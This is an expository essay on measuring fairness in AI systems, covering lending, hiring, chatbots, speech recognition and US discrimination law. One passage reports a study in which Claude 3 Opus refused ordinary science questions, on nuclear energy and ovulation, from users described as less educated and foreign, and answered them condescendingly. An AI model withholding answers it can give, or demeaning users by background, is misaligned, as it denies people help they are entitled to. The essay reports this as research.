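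An AI résumé screener may look fair because it cannot tell strong candidates from weak ones. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls this an illusion of neutrality and argues that audits should test competence as well as bias. A program that picks résumés at random will satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds on average, as the bank in Bargh and colleagues' example did. Auditors can test competence by giving the program pairs of résumés that experts have ranked and counting how often it picks the stronger one. This takes experts' time, and their rankings may be biased too.

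### One group gets worse treatment and nobody gains

Suppose a diagnostic program is right for 95 percent of patients in group A and 85 percent in group B. Its developer can make accuracy equal by lowering group A's figure to 85 percent. With 1,000 patients in each group, wrong diagnoses rise from 50 to 150 in group A and stay at 150 in group B, so no patient gets a better diagnosis. Justice Harlan warned about this kind of levelling down in *Cumming*.

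In 2023 Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued that common methods for enforcing parity often make results worse for the better-served group. If a formula penalizes only the gap between groups, lowering the higher figure reduces the penalty as much as raising the lower one. Lowering is usually easier, because a developer can make a program less accurate for group A by adding random errors, whereas improving it for group B may take better data. The researchers proposed setting minimum standards for every group and working to bring the worst-served group up to them.

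Their objection is weaker when people compete for a fixed number of places. If an employer with 100 jobs gives group A 50 of them instead of 60, group B gets ten more, so someone gains. Another reply is that equality has value apart from its effects on welfare, especially when a government makes the decision. A court that knowingly used a less reliable test of guilt for one group would wrong that group's members even if the test was better than nothing. That is a good reason to improve the test or stop using it, but not to make it equally unreliable for everyone.

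A parity rule might encourage developers to collect better data on group B, since otherwise they would have to sacrifice accuracy for group A. But a 2022 study by Fu and colleagues, cited in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026), found that such rules can reduce companies' incentive to invest in accuracy and leave every group worse off.

Narla's evaluation tested a widely available correction, ThresholdOptimizer from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, on eight prediction tasks in areas such as credit, criminal justice and health care. The software leaves the original model unchanged and chooses a separate cutoff for each group, sometimes picking between two cutoffs at random. When the gap in favorable predictions started above 20 percentage points, the software narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases, or 13 of 14 if groups of fewer than 30 people are left out.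 When the gap started below 5 points, the software widened it in 3 of 4 cases.

Two of the tasks involved predicting which borrowers would default. Each ratio in the table compares how often the program flagged members of two groups as likely defaulters.

| Loans and groups compared | Ratio before | Ratio after | Flagged before | Flagged after | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, lowest and highest income quarters | 2.78 | 0.97 | under 4% | about 40% | 20% |
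| Farm loans, partnerships and corporations | 0.65 | 1.04 | about 2% | 16–19% | 5% |

Measured by ratios, the software almost eliminated both disparities, but low-income borrowers would have lost much of their access to credit if a lender had refused everyone the program flagged. In every income group, the lender would have gone from turning away fewer than one in 25 Lending Club borrowers to turning away two in five. Only 20 percent of borrowers defaulted, so at least half of those refused would have repaid. The largest gap between income groups fell only from 2.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

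The parity requirement may not have caused most of that rise. The software also replaced the program's original cutoff with cutoffs that gave defaulters and repayers equal weight, which tends to produce more warnings when defaults are uncommon. Narla notes that separating the two effects would require another comparison, with equal weighting but no parity requirement.

The same change affects Narla's estimates of lost accuracy, but they still show that the loss can vary widely between programs that reach similar parity. On a task based on law school records, three programs each reduced the gap in predicted bar passage by about 96 percent. Two lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, while the third lost 1 point.

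*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different correction, which removes information about group membership from a model's internal workings. On a standard dataset of American incomes, the correction reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04, but the equalized-odds gap grew from 0.28 to 0.40. The model also became worse at ranking people. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner fell from 89 to 79 percent.

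Parikh and colleagues also cite a mathematical limit on accuracy under demographic parity. The two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. In the earlier loan example, 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B would repay, so the error rates must total at least 30 percentage points, however good the lender's information is. The limit does not determine how the errors are divided between the groups, so one group could bear all of them.

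Levelling down is the easiest of these problems to detect. To reveal it, a developer needs to publish each group's results before and after the correction, along with the gap between groups. A developer that knows the true outcomes already has these figures.

### Equal approvals with unequal effects over time

In 2018 Lydia Liu and colleagues studied what happens to borrowers after a lender adopts a parity rule. Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100. If the chance of repayment is p, the expected change is

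50p − 100(1 − p) = 150p − 100,

so a loan helps the borrower's score on average only if p is above two-thirds. A lender that approves 100 people in group B, each with a 90 percent chance of repaying, can expect to raise their scores by a total of 3,500 points. To match group A's approval rate, it approves another 200 people who each have a 50 percent chance. They can expect to lose 5,000 points in total, so the group as a whole ends up worse off than before. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, credit Liu and colleagues with showing that a single step of feedback is enough for a parity rule to harm the group it is meant to protect.

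Palit and colleagues studied the same question over many rounds of lending. They simulated 12,000 men and 12,000 women, using a dataset of American incomes in which men start out wealthier. Borrowers who repay become richer, and each approval encourages others in the applicant's group to apply. The table shows the results for lenders that learned to anticipate how applicants would respond. Wealth is measured in the simulation's own units.

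| What the lender aims for | Final gap in average wealth | Men's wealth gain divided by women's | Profit, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 4.67 | 7.50 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 1,087 | 3.98 | 7.44 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 47 | 1.05 | 4.91 |

The lender with the penalty for unequal true positive rates soon met its target, with approval rates for men and women within one percentage point. The penalty then stopped affecting its decisions, and it behaved much like the lender that optimized only for profit. Men filed four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in each round peaked early, at roughly 5 to 7 percent, and later fell to 1.8 percent.

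Loans were also unevenly spread within each sex. Across three versions of the lender that pursued equal opportunity, 15 to 26 percent of each group never received a loan. Palit and colleagues warn that a lender could achieve parity between groups while repeatedly lending to the same wealthy people in each. The percentages show that lending was concentrated, but wealth is only one possible reason.

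Another lender, which did not learn to anticipate applicants' responses, ended up approving almost everyone in most versions. It treated men and women nearly identically, but the final wealth gap was around 3,150, and men gained about ten times as much wealth as women.

These results depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. Palit and colleagues assumed that people in wealthier groups apply more often, which helps explain why an early lead grew. They also assumed that defaulting costs borrowers nothing, so the harm Liu and colleagues described could not occur. The simulations are good evidence that a wealth gap can grow even when approval rates among applicants are equal, but they cannot show how often this happens in real credit markets.

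To detect unequal outcomes from lending, a regulator would have to follow the finances of borrowers, rejected applicants and people who never applied. That takes years and sensitive data that no single lender holds. Attributing changes in borrowers' finances to the loans would also require comparing them with similar people who did not receive loans.

### Equal refusals with unequal routes to approval

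A lender may refuse two applicants when one needs another $200 of income to qualify and the other needs $400. Fang and colleagues call a systematic difference of this type masked inequality, because a lender can have it while satisfying the usual parity metrics. They define an applicant's effort as the smallest set of feasible changes that would lead to approval, with more weight on changes that are harder to make. For logistic regression, a common statistical model in credit scoring, they obtain

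effort = (t − z) / K,

where z is the applicant's score on the model's internal scale, t is the score needed for approval, and K depends on the model and on how difficult each change is assumed to be. The formula applies if the changes it calls for are feasible.

Fang and colleagues tested this on 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. About 93 percent of both women and men avoided serious default, and their average credit scores were nearly identical, but women had lower incomes and smaller loans. Fang and colleagues trained a model that satisfied demographic parity almost exactly, but the women it rejected still tended to be further from approval than the men. On average, the largest difference between the two groups' cumulative distributions of the effort needed for approval was 12.5 percentage points with the parity requirement and 12.6 without it.

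The evidence for this gap is suggestive but not strong. The result varied a lot across five runs, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points. Everyone in the data had received a mortgage, so the "rejected" applicants were borrowers the model classified as risky. The model was only 72 percent accurate, while approving everyone would have been 93 percent accurate. It therefore rejected many more people than accuracy alone would justify, and a real lender's rejected applicants might be quite different.

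Measuring effort usually requires judging, for example, whether it is harder to earn more or to pay off debt. But K in the formula above is the same for everyone, so if rejected women fall short of the required score by 0.6 on average and rejected men by 0.5, the women need 20 percent more effort whatever weights the auditor chooses. An auditor could therefore make a first comparison using only the scores and the cutoff. The weights still matter for telling applicants which changes to make and for setting an absolute limit on the gap.

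Lenders can also reduce the gap in effort while training the model. Fang and colleagues cut it by more than half with little loss of accuracy. When they accounted for how changing one feature affects others, they cut it by more than 90 percent but lost more accuracy. They caution that a gap in effort does not prove unfairness, since one group's rejected applicants may really be riskier. They recommend asking whether a lender could reduce the burden without seriously weakening its assessment of risk.

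### The dataset shows parity and the field does not

Hiring programs often use employers' past decisions as labels, but those decisions may be discriminatory. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with data from an audit study, in which researchers send out fictitious applications. The original researchers had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities, varying the applicants' ages while keeping their qualifications comparable. Employers called back 19 percent of the younger applicants and 14 percent of the middle-aged and older ones.

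Sariola and colleagues trained programs to imitate the employers. They first applied a common correction, which randomly deletes older applicants without callbacks until both age groups in the training data have the same callback rate. They then compared false positive rates, where a false positive is an applicant the program selects but who is labeled in the data as undeserving of a callback.

One program's false positive rate, judged against the employers' actual decisions, was 3.1 percentage points lower for younger applicants than for older ones, so the program seemed to favor older people slightly. But when an employer ignores a good older applicant because of age, that applicant appears in the data as undeserving, and selecting them counts as a mistake in favor of older people. Sariola and colleagues estimated which decisions age had influenced most and reversed them until callback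 rates in the test data were equal. The same program's false positive rate, measured against the adjusted data, was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants, and the difference for a second program, a neural network, was 9.5 points.

The error grew when the data were less balanced than in a controlled experiment. Sariola and colleagues removed some résumés so that speaking Spanish, which employers valued, became much more common among younger applicants. The neural network then appeared to favor older applicants by 11 points on the original labels and younger applicants by 27 points on the repaired labels.

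The repaired labels are only estimates, since nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback. Even so, a reversal of this size is good reason to distrust a parity test that relies on an employer's past decisions. An audit study gives better evidence, but it requires thousands of matched applications, takes up employers' time, and usually covers only the first stage of hiring.

Lenders have a related problem, because they learn whether an applicant would repay only if they approve the loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that an equal-opportunity test limited to approved applicants will always show a gap of zero. Suppose a lender approves 400 of the 500 people in group A who would repay, but only 40 of the 200 in group B. The true positive rates are 80 and 20 percent. But if the test counts only approved applicants, everyone it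 counts who would repay has been approved, so both rates are 100 percent.

One remedy is to predict how rejected applicants would have behaved, but this is only as good as the predictions. Another is to approve some of them at random and see who repays. In the earlier loan example, approving 100 of group A's rejected applicants at random would cost the lender about $140,000, because about 80 of them would default, and defaulting would harm those borrowers too.

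Testing a hiring program alone can also miss inequality that builds up over several steps. Suppose applicants from one group pass each of seven stages at 95 percent of the rate of another group. Every stage is well above the 80 percent warning line, but the group's overall success rate is 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent, of the other's. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that finds and shortlists candidates with software from an outside company. The audit found that unequal results can come from the interaction of software, staff decisions and poor data. To measure the combined effect, an auditor needs records from the agency, the software company and the employers. Barcelona Activa lacked key information about how the software matched candidates to jobs.

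## Chatbots and speech systems: the same product, unequal service

Lending and hiring programs produce decisions that an auditor can count. A chatbot turns almost nobody away, and everyone uses the same general-purpose model, but the quality of the answers can differ. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) point out in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that metrics such as demographic parity apply only when a program classifies people. Their study, which OpenAI ran on its own chatbot, ChatGPT, concerns fairness toward the person asking rather than toward someone a program is ranking.

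### Measuring the quality of an answer

An auditor can still run a parity test on a chatbot, with m as the average quality of the answers each group gets. But operators seldom know users' race or schooling, so the test depends on some signal of identity. Users may say who they are, or the chatbot may infer it from a name, a dialect or the language of the question. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared such signals across 14.8 million requests for advice. Different signals of the same identity changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways, and estimates of the gap between groups were unstable. Some signals are more likely than others to make a model infer the group, and each also changes the wording in other ways. A finding about users with typically Black names may therefore not hold for users who write in African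 American English.

Somebody also has to grade the answers. Multiple-choice questions come with an answer key, but people mostly ask chatbots open-ended questions. Researchers grade those answers using human raters, who are slow, or another AI model, which may share the faults of the model it grades.

Many studies keep the request fixed and swap only the user's identity. If q(x, A) is the grade for the answer to request x when the user seems to belong to group A, then

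gap = average over all requests x of [q(x, A) − q(x, B)].

Swapping the user's name isolates the effect of the identity signal, but it leaves out any difference in how the groups write. Suppose a chatbot's answers score 8 out of 10 for requests in fluent English and 6 for other requests, whatever the user's name. Swapping names would show no gap. But if 10 percent of group A's requests and 50 percent of group B's are not fluent, the groups' average scores in real use are 7.8 and 7.0.

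### Changing only the user's name

ChatGPT can store a user's first name and use it in later conversations. Eloundou and colleagues took real opening messages from users and generated new answers to each under different names. They analyzed 1.1 million distinct messages covering 66 common tasks, such as writing a résumé. A second OpenAI model, GPT-4o, graded the results.

The researchers used GPT-4o to rate the answers and found no statistically significant difference in quality by gender or race. They also used it to compare pairs of answers for harmful stereotypes. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting the first to women and the second to men could count as a stereotype. Because ChatGPT's answers vary at random, the researchers subtracted pairs in which the stereotype was reversed. If GPT-4o flagged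 10 pairs in 10,000 as stereotyped and 1 as the reverse, the net rate would be 0.09 percent.

On random English chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1 percent for every model tested. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2 percent when writing stories, while the others stayed below 1 percent on every task. Rates were roughly 3 to 12 times as high before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, which seems to have removed much of the bias.

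The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's stereotype ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison and did nearly as well as GPT-4o on gender, so the choice of grader could change what an audit finds.

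The study's great strength is that it used requests from real users. But it covered only the first message of each conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that swapping names cannot capture differences in writing style or in the topics people raise. Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's saved instructions.

OpenAI still runs a version of this test on new models. It uses more than 600 requests that produced high rates of bias in the older GPT-4o-mini, and divides the score by ten because these requests are about ten times harder than ordinary traffic. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 performed on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so these releases show no clear progress or decline. OpenAI used the same test for GPT-5.6 in mid-2026. The test compares only typically male and female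 names and provides no new data on race or on the accuracy of answers. Because its requests were chosen for the bias they produced in GPT-4o-mini, it may also miss stereotypes that are new to later models.

### Changing the user's described background

A much larger gap appeared when researchers described the user in more detail. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) placed a short biography before each multiple-choice question and compared the answers with the answers given without one. In one experiment, the biographies differed only in the user's education and country. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly.

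| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 passes almost any parity test on these figures. Claude's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower for less educated Americans than for highly educated ones, but the same gap among Iranians was 25.5 points. An auditor who compared countries using only highly educated users would have found no disadvantage for Iranians, which is the hidden-subgroup problem that Kearns and colleagues described. Llama was less accurate with any of these biographies than with none, even the educated American's. But its accuracy did not fall when Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted biographies from real doctoral students, so the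 exact wording matters a lot. Claude's score for less educated Iranians was also higher, at about 80 percent, with another set of biographies.

Refusals counted as incorrect answers and made up part of the gap. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when it had no biography and 3.0 percent for less educated Americans. It declined to tell a Russian villager which bombs release much of their energy as heat, though it answered "nuclear" without a biography. It also refused the villager's question about when ovulation occurs and suggested talking about fishing instead. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44 percent of Claude's responses to less educated users, and in less than 1 percent of those to highly educated ones.

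The experiment's design may have caused some of this. In several of the quoted answers, Claude wrote as if it were the villager, with phrases such as "In my village". It may have treated the biography as a character to play, which is less likely in an ordinary conversation where a user mentions their background in passing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that AI-written biographies can be caricatures, and one begins with a man called Jimmy who "didn't get much schoolin'". Their results are good evidence that a description of the user can change whether a model gives an answer it is able to give, but weak evidence of how often this happened to real people.

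The three models are now several generations old. Later studies have looked for similar effects using other tasks, so they can't show whether Claude's particular gap has closed. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) tested two models and found equal refusal rates across users' identities. The answers still differed systematically in sentiment, politeness and hedging, in ways that depended on the model. Software measured these qualities, but the measurements can't show who got better answers, since a cautious reply is sometimes more accurate.

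Stored memories are a more realistic version of the biography. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave models a memory of the user and then asked standard questions about other people's emotions, such as how someone in a described situation would feel. Human experts had already agreed on the right answers, which don't depend on who the user is, but the models did better when the memory described a more privileged user. This is strong evidence of an unjustified difference, though only on test questions.

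Auditors who read only a model's answers can also miss how it uses a user's identity. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) asked models for programming help on behalf of users with different described backgrounds. References to the user's nationality appeared in 30 percent of the models' reasoning sections but only 9 percent of the final responses. A mention does not prove that nationality affected the code, but auditors can use these mentions to decide what to check.

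*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes a design much closer to everyday use. Participants look up what ChatGPT has remembered about them, ask it 13 set questions from their own accounts, and send the answers to the researchers. The answers therefore reflect whatever personal information the product uses. But two participants' accounts can differ in hundreds of ways, so if the answers differed between groups, the researchers could not tell which part of a user's history caused the gap.

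### Dialect and fluency

Users' dialect can also reveal their background, even when they say nothing about themselves. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked for judgments about the writer. The models associated African American English with much more negative traits than they expressed when asked about African Americans directly. They were also more likely to assign less prestigious jobs to its speakers than to speakers of standard American English, and more likely to convict them of crimes.

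The experiment measures how a model judges writers, not the quality of service it gives them. It matters for chatbots because a company could train a model to speak well of every racial group and still leave these associations in place, and users would have no way to notice them.

Studies from 2026 still find dialect bias, but their tests differ too much to show whether it has shrunk. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used pairs of tweets with the same meaning and found that models still linked African American English to racial stereotypes. Further training reduced the average gap when a model judged one tweet at a time, but the improvement was unreliable when it judged both versions together. A developer who tested only single tweets would therefore have overestimated the improvement. Naming the dialects made the bias worse, which is hard to reconcile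 with Hofmann's finding that models respond more cautiously when race is explicit.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the method to judgments about housing and added two Nigerian varieties of English. They examined the probabilities a model assigns to possible words, because the text it produces may look harmless. They found one bias linked to race and another to prestige, so a test that covers only American dialects would miss some of the people affected.

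*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared users who stated their identity with users who only signaled it through dialect, on 706 prompts that Google's Gemma-3-12B sometimes refused. Stating an identity led to more refusals, with significant differences between racial groups, while writing in dialect led to far fewer. A lower refusal rate can mean less protection for dialect users if the model's safeguards fail to recognize their harmful requests. The result comes from one fairly small model, but it shows why an auditor needs to know which refusals were justified.

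The best recent evidence on people who learned English as a second language concerns the quality of writing help. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) turned about 174,000 real requests into 190,911 versions that varied in fluency, then tested 34 models whose weights anyone can download. The models did not copy users' spelling mistakes, but their answers did reflect the vocabulary and organization of the requests. The overall quality of the answers differed substantially between the least and most fluent requests.

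This design varies how people write, so it captures some of what a name swap misses. It also shows a gap in recent models that can be explained without prejudice, since a model may be matching the style of the prompt. That could suit someone chatting, but a person who asks in hesitant English for help with a job application probably wants a fluent letter.

Replacing a user's dialect with standard English can also be a problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used tweets to test which continuation a model rated more likely. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models rated "I'm going to stay in my room" more likely than "Imma stay in my room". All six favored standard English overall. If a user wants help continuing their own message, switching to standard English changes their voice without asking. But a chatbot that answered every such user in dialect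 could sound mocking. The right style depends on what the person is trying to write, so neither always matching the user nor always using standard English would treat people equally well.

### Speech recognition

A speech system's mistakes are easier to count. The usual measure is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the system replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person said. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers.

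Those recordings captured how people actually talk, so the test did not depend on researchers imitating a dialect. But the figures describe the products of 2020, and speech technology has changed a great deal since then. Running current systems on the same recordings would show how far the gap has narrowed.

The error rate also gives every word equal weight. If a patient says "I can't take the blue pill" and the transcript reads "I can take the blue pill", one word in six is wrong and the meaning is reversed, but the error counts no more than a dropped "um". Researchers can make the test more useful by choosing a setting where mistakes matter. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) evaluated speech recognition on conversations between home-care nurses and their Black and white patients.

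Speech systems' failures can harm users in ways that a transcript does not record. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied African Americans' experiences with voice technology and found that its failures left them feeling like outsiders. Someone who gives up on a voice assistant also drops out of the company's usage data, much as the children who stopped attending a distant school dropped out of the figures on spending per pupil.

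Programs that recognize who is speaking, for example to unlock an account, have shown a similar gap. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* reports average accuracy of 78 percent for white speakers, 70 percent for Latino speakers, 66 percent for Black speakers and 61 percent for Asian speakers. The commercial product in the study, a 2021 version from Microsoft, could handle only 24 speakers at a time, so that part of the evidence comes from very few people.

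### Language, units and the cost of an answer

Language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies often charge by the token. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Suppose a question and its answer take 500 tokens in English and 1,500 in a second language. At the same price per token, someone using the second language pays three times as much and reaches any token limit three times as fast. The ratio depends on how each model divides text, so the 2023 figures do not describe every current model.

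Quality also varies by language. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of earlier studies, reports that models trained mostly on English make more errors and are less safe in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. In one test, models were highly accurate on questions about American culture but did worse on questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic. That comparison changes both the topic and the language. Asking about Ethiopia in English as well would show whether the models lack the knowledge or cannot use it in Amharic. A developer would need different data to fix each problem.

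Even within English, the units a person uses can make an answer more expensive. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that models recalled facts less accurately when a question used a system of measurement other than the model's default. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy but took more computation. If a company charged for that reasoning, people who used other units would pay more for answers that others got without it. A parity test that measured only accuracy would show the gap narrowing but miss the difference in price.

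### When different answers are owed

Some questions have different correct answers for different people, so a difference between groups is not always a sign of trouble. In the United States, the military draft applies only to men. An employer that bans headwear can refuse to let one job applicant wear a baseball cap, but the law generally requires it to accommodate another's hijab. A chatbot that gave both applicants the same advice would mislead one of them.

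*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 assumed groups should get the same treatment. A model that ignored group differences could score perfectly on those 32 tests. The paper connects this to Google's Gemini producing images of racially diverse Nazis, where a general push for diversity overrode historical fact. It also cites evidence from medicine that models which ignore group differences can be worse at correcting racial disparities.

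They built eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, 1,000 questions call for distinguishing between groups and 1,000 call for treating them the same. On the first 1,000, let A be the number of times the model picks the right group, B the number of times it picks the wrong one, and C the number of times it says there is no difference. Then

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C).

A model that always answered "no difference" would score zero here but get the other 1,000 questions right. A second measure, contextual awareness, penalizes a model for distinguishing groups when it shouldn't. Wang and colleagues tested ten models and concluded that greater general ability was not enough to solve the problem, and that common methods for reducing bias could make it worse.

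Half of the sets concern facts, such as which religious groups could plausibly claim asylum from a particular country. The rest concern value judgments, such as whether a profession should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets whose values they accept and not to average the scores. A model that scores low on the legal questions gets the law wrong, but a low score on the recruitment questions may mean only that its answers don't match the question writers' values.

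*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation for the failures. It argues that models often have the relevant knowledge but default to equal treatment, a shortcut it calls formal equality, because that rule is easier to apply. Asking a model to identify any relevant difference before deciding significantly improved results for ten models on four benchmarks. This suggests that the models already had some of the knowledge they seemed to lack. But the instruction could also lead a model to treat irrelevant differences as relevant, so anyone who uses this method should also check contextual awareness.

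Recognizing a relevant difference is not the same as giving some users less. Explaining the draft differently to a man and a woman gives each of them correct information. Withholding a basic fact about ovulation from a villager leaves him worse informed, and nothing about living in a village makes the fact less true or less useful. An auditor can separate these cases by grading each answer against what would be right for that user. If r(x, A) is the best answer to question x for a user in group A, and f(x, A) is the answer the chatbot gives, the requirement is

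closeness of f(x, A) to r(x, A) = closeness of f(x, B) to r(x, B).

This parity test compares the quality of answers and allows their content to differ. On most questions r is the same for everyone, and the test reduces to the ordinary swap. The test does not settle cases where the chatbot is guessing. Eloundou and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes recommended Asian restaurants to users with Asian-sounding names. A name is poor evidence of what someone wants to eat, even if a few users might welcome the suggestion, and the chatbot could ask instead.

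Somebody still has to decide what r is, and no company can write it down in advance for a product with millions of uses. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that nobody can prescribe a single fair outcome for such a system, but that it is possible to specify the steps its developers and the organizations deploying it should follow. For instance, a hospital that gives patients a chatbot can have its doctors decide which differences between patients should change the advice, and then test the answers in the languages those patients speak.

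## What the law has required since Brown, and what it requires of AI systems

Companies that use AI to decide whom to hire, lend to or admit cannot freely choose what to equalize across groups, because discrimination law covers many of these decisions. *Brown* ended legal segregation in public schools but left open whether a rule that applies identically to everyone is lawful if it disadvantages one group much more than others.

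American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more heavily without adequate justification. The Constitution prohibits only intentional discrimination, while some civil rights statutes also cover unequal effects.

### Griggs and the four-fifths rule

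Before 1965, Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina employed Black workers only in its labor department, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job anywhere else in the plant. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, took effect, the company began requiring new employees outside the labor department to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of its Black men.

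The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black workers in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). It read Title VII as forbidding practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show a business need for them. Duke Power could not show one, because white employees it had hired before the diploma rule did the same jobs well without diplomas. The Court also noted that the plaintiffs had gone to inferior segregated schools, the kind of history Judge Waring had dismissed in *Thompson v. Gibbes*.

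Under *Griggs*, an employer must justify a practice that causes a gap in hiring rates, but it does not have to hire at equal rates. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) says Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A plaintiff must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by proposing a less exclusionary alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

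In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued guidelines on how large a gap should prompt concern. Under their four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if

group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate < 0.8.

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) shows that the result depends on where an agency applies the rule. Connecticut gave a written test to employees who wanted permanent jobs as welfare supervisors, then chose among those who passed.

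| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Black candidates passed the test at less than four-fifths of the white rate, but they did better than white candidates in the final promotions. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense against the claims of four Black employees who had failed the test after working provisionally as supervisors. The Court ruled for the employees, five to four. Like the constitutional right in *McCabe*, Title VII's protection belongs to individuals, so promoting other Black candidates did not excuse a test that might have excluded these four without good reason.

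Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so the group's final result should matter. He also feared that public employers without money to validate their tests would resort to quotas. In this case, the ratio would have been 0.81 if five more Black candidates had passed, and moving the pass mark would have been much cheaper than proving that the test identified good supervisors.

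The rule has other weaknesses as a measure. The gap it allows shrinks in proportion to the highest group's selection rate, from ten percentage points when an employer selects half of that group to one point when it selects 5 percent. The result also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, although the second group fails five times as often.

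The guidelines therefore tell agencies to consider statistical significance too. A ratio of 0.6 may be due to chance if each group has ten applicants, while a ratio of 0.9 may count as adverse impact if each has ten thousand. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity, but not age or disability. Employers are supposed to keep the records, and the EEOC or a private plaintiff can use them in court, where judges may use a different test.

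### When the Constitution requires proof of intent

Three months after *Griggs*, the Court decided a case in which a city had achieved numerical equality by no longer running any public swimming pools. Jackson, Mississippi, had five pools, four for white residents and one for Black residents. After a court ruled against its segregated facilities, the city desegregated its parks and golf courses, but it closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth.

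In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971) the Court upheld the pool closures by five votes to four. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the city had denied pools to everyone, and that judges should not strike down an otherwise lawful act because of its motives. Any parity test on access to city pools would show a gap of zero. Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that closing the pools to avoid mixed swimming expressed an official view that Black people were unfit to share them. His reading of this levelling down fits the reasoning of *Brown* better than the majority's does.

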